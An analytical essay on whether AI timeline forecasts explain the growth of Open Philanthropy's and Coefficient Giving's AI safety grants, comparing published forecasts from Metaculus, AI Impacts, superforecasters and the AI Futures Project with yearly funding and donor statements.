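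Berger's letter cites both better models and shorter timelines, but uses them to explain different things, a distinction that would be lost if a coder recorded only which reasons appear. Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. He attributes the increase to better models, which let researchers run more informative experiments. Once there were enough useful research directions, the main shortages were money and talent, so his staff issued a detailed call for proposals and simplified their approvals. By his account, most of the increase was a direct response to better models. He discusses his own shorter timelines separately, as a reason to pay more attention to the possibility that AI arrives soon.

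Longer documents also tend to get more marks under this scheme. Two of the three documents with no marks are short grant pages, where a missing reason means very little. Coders could also disagree about the vaguer statements. For example, Coefficient Giving introduces Project Tailwind with the sentence "The world is not ready for transformative AI", which could mean that AI is close or only that preparations are poor. A proper study would draw documents at random from each year, match them by length and grant size, and have two people code them without seeing the dates.

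### Dividing the capital between worldviews

In January 2018 Karnofsky explained how Open Philanthropy expected to divide its money among very different causes. He used "worldview" to mean a debatable set of beliefs that favours one kind of giving. For example, people disagree about whether a chicken's welfare counts for anything next to a person's, and about how much weight to give future generations. If Open Philanthropy had scored every grant on a single scale, nearly all the money would have gone to whichever worldview came out ahead. Karnofsky instead wanted to divide the capital into "buckets", each with its own standard for a good grant.

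He thought funding categories aimed at improving the very long-term future, including AI, would probably receive at least half of all available capital. About 10% would go to straightforward charity, such as GiveWell's recommendations. Good Ventures would make the final decision.

This was potentially a far bigger commitment to AI than any single grant, but Karnofsky's reasons were mostly philosophical. He had come to take the interests of future generations more seriously, and he thought other philanthropists neglected them. He discussed the timing of AI only briefly, writing that if Open Philanthropy's views on transformative AI were right, this was an unusually good moment to influence the long-term future. He cited no recent AI result, and he thought the organisation's giving might not peak for ten years or more.

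Karnofsky also sketched a rule that would have tied budgets to a forecast. Under a deal between worldviews, the long-term buckets would get extra money if the risk of civilisation permanently collapsing within 100 years rose above some level, and lose money if it fell below another. He didn't propose the levels. Even with them, changes in AI timelines would hardly have affected budgets. If a forecaster moved transformative AI from 2060 to 2035 but thought it equally dangerous on either date, the risk over the century would stay about the same, and so would the budget.

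He wanted to avoid frequent changes to each cause's budget and to spread large changes, especially cuts, over several years, because specialists need stable budgets to plan. A funder following that policy could accept a forecast in 2018 that advanced AI would arrive much sooner, but not fully adjust its budget until 2021. Anyone testing whether forecasts changed Open Philanthropy's grants therefore has to allow for a delay, which makes a forecast's effect easier to miss or to confuse with the effect of a later milestone.

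### Timelines that advisers kept quiet

One participant in the 2025 dispute over Open Philanthropy's beliefs remembered a private talk in 2018, hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy either worked closely with or regarded as senior advisers on AI. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality, because they feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous.

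This is one person's memory of an event seven years earlier, with no names to check. But the motive is credible because others in the field shared it. Cotra, for example, left her 2020 report as a draft partly because of a similar worry.

If the recollection is accurate, public documents from those years understate how seriously Open Philanthropy's circle took early dates. Karnofsky had already published his estimate of at least 10% by 2036, which was moderate enough to be safe to print, so the views kept private would likely have been the more alarming ones.

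By 2026 Coefficient Giving had become much more open about AI timelines. In April George Rosenfeld, who helps run its AI and biosecurity work, wrote to his family and friends about why AI could transform the world in the coming years. Coefficient Giving published the letter a month later as *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI*, hoping that more people would have such conversations. So if a careful count found many more mentions of timelines in 2026 than in 2018, part of the increase would come from a greater willingness to talk about them.

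### What donors were willing to defend

In June 2024 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would leave a few smaller causes and, by default, stop expanding into new ones. These causes accounted for less than 5% of Good Ventures' annual grantmaking, and it still expected its giving through Open Philanthropy to grow. The decision ruled out some work related to AI, including research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration. Many people had spent the previous two years shortening their estimates of when AI might arrive, but the announcement included nothing about timing.

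Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that supports the AI safety community, said in a podcast that he believes Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation in 2023 or early 2024. From then on, Habryka said, a project had to be obviously free of reputational risk, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with the donors to argue for exceptions. Habryka has a grievance, since Open Philanthropy had stopped funding much of Lightcone's work, and the hosts acknowledged that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record a reply but sent a written response, which the hosts read at the end.

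Moskovitz had already discussed the decision at length on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thought "PR risk" was too narrow a description, because each grant also used up his energy, attention and political influence, which he called "more finite than capital". But he accepted that reputation was part of it, writing that he couldn't divorce himself from responsibility for grantees, "reputationally or otherwise". He and Habryka disagree mainly about how much of the decision reputation explains.

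Moskovitz also said he wouldn't explain particular decisions because, in his experience, "additional information is used as additional attack surface area". This is unusually direct evidence that reasons were deliberately left out of the public record. Hidden worries about reputation could have affected which AI projects got money, and a coding scheme with no category for reputation would not detect that effect. But the evidence doesn't suggest that these worries drove AI safety funding as a whole, because the cuts were small and Good Ventures partly reversed them in 2025, when it became open again to funding work on digital minds.

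In the same announcement, Open Philanthropy said it had historically focused on finding enough outstanding grants to meet Good Ventures' spending targets, and had come much closer to those targets over the previous couple of years. It now had to apply a higher standard to grants that would draw on the donors' limited attention, and it began looking harder for other donors.

### Reasons supplied afterwards

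Berger's 2026 letter sums up the case for anticipatory field-building with the claim that Open Philanthropy "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" seven years before ChatGPT. The claim comes from a list of achievements that his staff compiled when the organisation changed its name, by which time it was clear that betting on AI had been prescient.

Berger's best example is a training programme now called MATS. It was a student side project when Open Philanthropy first gave it $250,000 in 2019, and its first cohort had five fellows. It now trains about 100 people at a time, and over 80% of its alumni report working full time in AI safety or security. Funders looking back tend to remember grants like this one and forget less successful ones. But Berger does say that the early grants "felt highly speculative at the time", which fits a grant programme based on a modest probability of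 an early date better than one based on confidence in it.

It can also be hard to tell whose reasons a document gives. In a 2024 introduction to its staff's writings on AI, Open Philanthropy said that it had no "institutional view" and that programme staff often disagreed. Yudkowsky remembers its employees telling him otherwise. Either way, one employee's forecast is weak evidence of why another made a grant, unless the second employee cites it.

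### Urgency in 2026

Coefficient Giving's recent documents describe two deadlines, one set by AI and the other by donors. Its September post on expanding its AI work mentions a team that Claire Zabel started in 2025 to plan for transformative AI arriving within a few years. The other AI teams still plan for a range of timelines. Coefficient Giving had also begun making much larger grants, and most of its grants above $20 million for catastrophic risks had come in 2026, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to start an institute.

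That speed would make sense if AI were only a few years away, or if a large amount of money were about to arrive with too few organisations ready to use it. The Transformative AI Fund relies entirely on the second argument. Its team cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that people enriched by AI could add $37–100 billion a year to intended philanthropic spending, and her view that the next 12 to 18 months will largely determine whether organisations can grow in time. The fund started with about $1 million, and its small grants are meant to produce organisations that richer donors can support later.

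That wealth depends on the companies whose technology worries the funders. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that Berger's projection of about $40 billion a year assumed that Anthropic and OpenAI would list their shares. Chen asked several people that October how likely AI companies were to lose 80% of their value within two years. One thought the loss of donations might matter less than it seemed, because safety funding would be worth much less after such a fall. A crash could therefore weaken both arguments for haste. If budgets then fell, it would be hard to tell whether donors had run out of money or stopped expecting AI soon.

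### Checking the documents against one another

Despite these problems, dated documents limit what anyone can plausibly claim later. Karnofsky published his forecast in 2016 and explained how his priorities would have differed without it, so nobody can reasonably say that Open Philanthropy invented its interest in timelines after ChatGPT. Admissions that embarrass the writer deserve extra weight. Berger wrote in March 2026 that people with short timelines had predicted AI progress much better than he had, and that for several years he had half expected a slowdown that didn't happen.

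The reasons given for grants to other causes offer a rough comparison. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for the following year, and it later raised that to $1 billion, mainly because it expected more giving from Good Ventures and other donors. Shorter AI timelines are not an obvious reason to spend more on preventing malaria, so the expectation of more money seems enough on its own to produce a very large increase. Over roughly the same period, the AI safety programme went from $351 million in 2025 to more than $1 billion. The comparison is loose because the GiveWell increase is measured from a plan and the AI safety increase from the previous year's spending. Still, it makes it hard to attribute most of the 2026 growth in AI safety grants to shorter timelines.

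In his March letter, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Berger, warned that AI giving might not "increase dramatically in 2026". He wrote that staff might spend their time helping to found organisations that could absorb larger sums in 2027 and 2028. Six months later, Coefficient Giving expected its AI safety commitments to almost triple. Its two main reasons for urgency were already present in March, when Berger was taking short timelines more seriously and expected the AI boom to create new donors. Either those reasons became considerably stronger over the summer or something else led to the increase. One possibility is a project that spring to speed up grantmaking, after which a typical grant needed active approval from only one person besides its investigator.

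## Public forecast series as a measurable link

Funders have published their own timelines only a few times: Karnofsky in 2016 and 2021, Cotra in 2020 and 2022, and Beckstead in 2022. These are too few to compare with yearly grants. Other people have published AI forecasts more regularly. If funders' beliefs changed roughly as those forecasts did, the forecasts could fill the gaps, and anyone could check whether a milestone changed the forecasts and whether funding followed.

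### The forecasters and their questions

The prediction site Metaculus opened a question on "weakly general" AI on 18 January 2020. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reprints the criteria. A single system must pass a Turing test at the level of the Loebner Prize's silver award, score 90% on a set of common-sense language puzzles, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, and explore all of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. A typical graduate could do all of this. A second question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, has stricter criteria, including robotic skills and a two-hour conversation with judges trying to identify the machine. Anyone can answer either question without staking money.

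AI Impacts surveys researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences. It asks when machines working without human help will be able to do every task better than people and at lower cost, and tells respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, up from 738 in 2022. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still listed the results as coming soon.

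The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters in its 2022 tournament and has surveyed both groups in a regular panel since June 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters earned the title years ago in a geopolitical forecasting tournament, and the rest earned it by doing very well on similar questions on a public site. Their proven record is on questions about events such as elections and wars, with answers known within a year or so.

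The AI Futures Project's series comes from a few professional AI forecasters. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reconstructs Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's median forecasts from their old posts, going back to 2018 for Kokotajlo.

| Median date given by | Before GPT-3 | Late 2020 and 2021 | Summer 2022 | 2023–24 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
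| Metaculus, weakly general AI | – | 2032, then 2047 | 2029 | 2025 | – | – |
| Metaculus, general AI | – | about 2070 | – | 2033, then 2031 | – | 2032, then 2030 |
| AI Impacts surveys | 2061 | – | 2060 | 2047 | – | – |
| Superforecasters | – | – | 2060 | – | – | 2047 |
| Kokotajlo | 2070, then 2050 | 2030, then 2029 | 2029 | 2027 | 2028, then 2030 | 2029 |
| Lifland | – | 2060 | 2050 | 2038, then 2032 | 2031, then 2035 | 2033 |

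The 2026 entries for Kokotajlo and Lifland are from April, before a much larger update in November. The rows describe different technologies, so a gap between two rows may reflect only a difference in definitions. Changes within a row are more informative, although the superforecasters answered differently worded questions in 2022 and 2026.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

The median forecast on the weakly general AI question was 2032 in August 2020, three months after GPT-3 came out, which was its earliest date until 2022. It then rose to 2047 by October 2021, according to a comment on Leong (2022), *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*. The commenter wondered whether people were reacting to the absence of GPT-4. Open Philanthropy called for proposals on aligning large neural networks that same month. If this series were used as a proxy for the funder's beliefs, it would imply that staff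 had come to expect weakly general AI 15 years later just before they issued the call.

Kokotajlo moved much further and didn't move back. His median went from about 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 that November, though the later figure was for a "point of no return", which might come before AGI. Lifland was still at 2060 in 2021. He discounted the views of people in AI safety because he thought the field attracted people with short timelines.

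The sharpest fall on Metaculus came in April 2022, when the median forecast for weakly general AI dropped from about 2042 to 2033 in roughly two weeks. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) links the drop to three releases: the image generator DALL-E 2, Google's language model PaLM, and DeepMind's Chinchilla paper on training models more efficiently. Scott Alexander found the size of the reaction odd, because he could think of four or five equally exciting results from the past decade, including GPT-3, yet these three had halved the predicted time remaining. As another possible explanation, he noted that many of Metaculus's AI forecasters read LessWrong, where Yudkowsky had just published a despairing essay with almost no new argument about dates.

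New forecasters were also arriving. Their number rose from 284 to 354 in a month, so the median could have fallen without anybody changing their mind. The effect has a limit, though. If all 70 newcomers had given very early dates, and everyone counted equally, the new median would have been the date that had previously stood at about the 38th percentile. That could account for several years of the fall, because the forecasts were spread over decades. (Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so newcomers could have moved it further.)

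By 19 June the median had fallen another three years, to January 2029. In May, DeepMind had released Gato, a single network that could chat and play Atari games. One forecaster said he had moved his estimate from 2034 to 2026 because of Gato, since his main doubt had been whether anyone would bother to combine word tasks and video games in one system. His update was reasonable given how Metaculus had worded the question, but it had little to do with when AI will transform the economy, which was what funders wanted to know.

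ChatGPT had less effect. The New Savanna blog post *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022) records a median of March 2029 on 3 July and October 2027 on 9 December, nine days after ChatGPT's release. It concludes that ChatGPT had moved the forecast "not by much". Ten days after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, the median for weak AGI was a little over two years away and the median for general AI about ten, according to Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023). Commenters who plotted the general AI series saw dates drift later through 2021 and then move sharply earlier around the start of 2022. Gwern dated the turn to December 2021 but couldn't think of any result from that month to explain it. Another reader thought the data were too noisy to identify a month.

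The researchers in the AI Impacts surveys changed their forecasts at a different time. In the 2022 survey, which ran from June to August, after PaLM and Gato, their median forecast was 2060, one year earlier than in the 2016 survey. By October 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, it was 2047. AI Impacts had added four publication venues for the 2023 survey, but Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report in the final version of their paper that respondents from the new venues held much the same views as the others.

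Hobbyist forecasters changed their forecasts most in spring 2022, while published researchers changed theirs only after ChatGPT's release. The choice of series therefore determines whether forecasts appear to have changed before or after the release.

The researchers' answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, those asked to name a year for a 50% chance gave one 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities in fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years. This gap is larger than the 13-year shift between surveys. It can't explain the shift, since AI Impacts used both versions every time, but it suggests that many respondents had no settled date in mind. The date they gave for a 10% chance moved much less than the 50% date, from 2029 to 2027.

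### Updates that came late or went the other way

In December 2022 Matthew Barnett, who had offered bets against short timelines earlier that year, published *Updating my AI timelines*. His median for transformative AI was now 2047. He listed ChatGPT among the causes, but wrote that his update reflected "my own prior state of ignorance" rather than a major new ability in the model. He had previously gotten incoherent dialogue from GPT-3 because he was bad at writing prompts, and he learned from ChatGPT what the older model could already do.

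Judging by its date, Barnett's update was a response to ChatGPT, but much of the evidence behind it had been available since 2020. He also mentioned a model he had built, the prospect of companies spending $10–100 billion on training, and almost everyone else's move towards earlier dates. A reader who replied to him had seen the same things in ChatGPT and become more worried about the danger, but still expected AGI between 2032 and 2042, as before. A donor who reacted like that would give more for a reason that no forecast series would show.

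Some forecasts moved later as AI improved. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a 2019 survey in which Baobao Zhang and colleagues questioned researchers who had answered the 2016 survey. Their combined median forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, over a period that included AlphaZero and GPT-2. Part of this shift may come from wording, because the 2019 team rewrote many of the questions, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

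Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also moved later, in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he gave these probabilities that AI would be able to automate all AI research and development:

| | Start of 2025 | After GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| By the start of 2029 | about 25% | about 15% |
| By the start of 2033 | about 50% | 45% |

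By METR's measure, AI progress was faster in 2025 than it had been historically. The length of software tasks that AI could complete half the time had been doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 210 days before. But Greenblatt had thought even faster progress quite plausible, so the year was still a disappointment. He told a reader that the update "isn't mostly from GPT-5" and that the release had only prompted him to write it up. His new forecast implies that a grant is worth 40% less to a funder whose grants produce their benefits within four years, and 10% less to one planning eight years ahead.

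*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks people who have forecast AGI at least twice. In 2023 and 2024, most moved their forecasts to earlier dates. In 2025, everyone who changed their forecast except Benjamin Todd moved it later, and everyone who changed theirs between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The visualization relies on rounded dates and on judgments about whether definitions matched, but the reversal also appears in Kokotajlo's and Lifland's own records.

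### One series beside the grants

The Metaculus question on general AI best overlaps the years when Open Philanthropy's spending grew most. The amounts below are those given earlier for Open Philanthropy's AI safety work.

| Year | Median date for general AI | Years away | Open Philanthropy's AI safety money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2070 | 50 | about $50 million (Grilo's trend line) |
| 2023 | about 2033 (March) | 10 | about $46 million |
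| 2024 | 2031 (December) | 6–7 | $168 million |
| 2025 | September 2032 (March 2026) | 6–7 | $351 million |
| 2026 | April 2030 (after 10 November) | 3–4 | over $1 billion (expected) |

The 2020 amount is a point on a fitted line. The 2023 amount uses a narrower definition than the later amounts, which exaggerates the rise in 2024. The March 2026 reading comes from a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, and the latest comes directly from Metaculus.

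The median forecast moved almost four decades earlier between 2020 and 2023, while AI safety funding hardly changed. Funding then grew about twentyfold from 2023 to late 2026, although the median moved only about three more years earlier.

Several explanations from the earlier cases could explain why funding did not respond to the public forecast before 2023. The funder may have needed only a minimum probability to act, or it may have been limited by a shortage of grantmakers or the loss of assets in 2022. Open Philanthropy's leaders may also have disagreed with the forecast.

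Grants may also have followed the forecasts with a lag. If Open Philanthropy takes about two years to hire grantmakers and find projects, the shift to earlier forecast dates in 2022 could explain the growth in grants in 2024. But an analyst who can choose any lag will usually find one that fits. A real lag should be about the same length each time, so the drift to later dates in 2025 should slow the growth of grants in 2027. The result will be hard to interpret if newly rich donors start giving that year.

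The most useful part of the record is 2025, when commitments more than doubled while the best-known forecasters pushed their dates back. A funder following those forecasts would have had reason to slow down, unless it was still responding to earlier updates. Berger's March 2026 letter gives some support to that explanation, since he was moving towards short timelines just after several forecasters had moved away from them. But he attributed most of the growth in technical grants to better models.

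The last row also has a timing problem, because Coefficient Giving's expansion was under way by September 2026, before the year's biggest forecast updates in November.

A full series from 2015 to 2026 would give only 12 yearly points, or 11 changes. If funding rose in nine of those changes and forecasts moved earlier in eight, we would expect the two to match (funding up and forecasts earlier, or neither) about seven times by chance. An analyst can also choose among half a dozen forecast series and several lags. Milestones and donors' wealth were changing in the same years, and with so few points, no statistical method can separate their effects from those of forecasts. The table can rule out simple explanations, such as a budget that tracks the public median year by year, but it can't show what caused the budget to change.

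### Whether the forecasts match funders' beliefs

In summer 2022, the medians in the first table ranged from 2029 to 2060. Cotra's median, published that August, was about 2040, near the middle. That spread was larger than almost any change that a milestone caused in a single series.

The superforecasters are the least suitable stand-in for Open Philanthropy. Their training-cost forecasts were far below Cotra's, which turned out to be close. Their views on AGI also varied with the question. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives their median for an advanced AI system, with criteria much like those on Metaculus, as 2060, compared with 2046 for the tournament's experts. But in the follow-up survey, the superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, which implies a much later median.

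The Forecasting Research Institute later found that both groups had underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks, according to its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The spring 2026 survey had a similar problem. Experts and superforecasters expected that by the end of the year AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours. METR measured a model at just over three hours before the survey closed.

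That survey also produced the median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, published in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). These dates are much later than the other forecasts of 2026, but the question was unusual. It asked when more than half the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does. AGI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The dates also assume that this happens before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely.

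Experts put a quarter of their conditional probability before 2039. Multiplying that by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI within 13 years. (The same rough method puts the unconditional median in the late 2050s.) Karnofsky's standard in 2016 was at least a 10% chance within 20 years. By that standard, even the panel that seems most relaxed about AI gives a funder more than enough reason to act, though the headline year alone doesn't show this.

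At the other end, the AI Futures Project brought its forecast dates forward by about a year and a half in April 2026, partly because AI agents had become much better at programming (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed little in August. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

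The forecasters named METR's report on Anthropic as the biggest single cause of the change in their forecast. From it they estimated that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given under a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. Forecasters rarely record their expectations and then report how much a surprise changed them, so this case shows unusually well how evidence changed a forecast. But these forecasters don't control a large grant budget, so the case doesn't show that the forecast changed funding.

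Other well-informed people saw the same report and changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He thought many people were making updates that public information had justified months before, much as Barnett had done with ChatGPT. If he is right, the date of a forecast update often doesn't show when the evidence for it appeared.

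The most relevant forecasts may never have been public. OpenAI's employees used to vote every year on when AGI would arrive, and a journalist reported in February 2020, before GPT-3, that half of them expected it within 15 years. Several of those employees left to found Anthropic. A yearly record of that vote would be better evidence about their decisions than any Metaculus forecast.

### Forecasters and the field they belong to

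A forecast works best as a link between milestones and money if the forecasters are independent of the funders, but many are not. Open Philanthropy made its small grant to AI Impacts in 2016, the year of the first survey, and later funded the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. There is little sign that this funding shifted the forecasts towards the funder's views, since both organisations reported medians at least as late as the funder's own.

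A bigger concern is that forecasters draw on one another's views. Lifland described his 2021 timelines as roughly the same as Karnofsky's and quoted Karnofsky's three probabilities. He thinks that reflecting further on Cotra's update may have helped shorten his median by January 2024, and that spending time among people with shorter timelines shortened it again that year. Any match between his forecasts and Open Philanthropy's would therefore partly reflect the funder's influence on him. Kokotajlo announced his move to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Greenblatt. The Metaculus page for general AI lists the AI Futures Project's November post among the factors that affect the forecast, and the text of the weakly general question cites two surveys of AI researchers. Agreement among the four series may therefore be much weaker evidence than agreement among four independent ones.

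Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) that forecasting helps hold the AI safety community together, along with its web forums, careers advice, research and prize competitions. On this view, forecasts are part of the field that the grants were building, so they can't serve as outside evidence of why it grew. The FTX Future Fund's competition closely fits this description. This doesn't mean the forecasts were wrong. The superforecasters predicted training costs and benchmarks less accurately than people closer to the field, but closeness to the field hasn't always helped. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, respondents to a survey of forecasts for 2025, who resembled the AI safety community, mostly overestimated that year's benchmark results. About half of them expected human-level AI by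 2030.

Ahmed and colleagues' account also suggests that funding could influence forecasts. Safety grants pay for courses, forums and fellowships, which introduce people to arguments for short timelines. Some of those people then forecast on Metaculus, and the median forecast moves earlier. Funding would then rise before the forecast moved, with no milestone involved.

Surveying the same people repeatedly prevents newcomers from shifting the average. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with 264 panelists who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale in summer 2025 and again nine months later. The experts' average rose by 0.20 of a level and the superforecasters' by 0.39. However, the panel started two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, too late to record how its members reacted to the milestones that matter most here.
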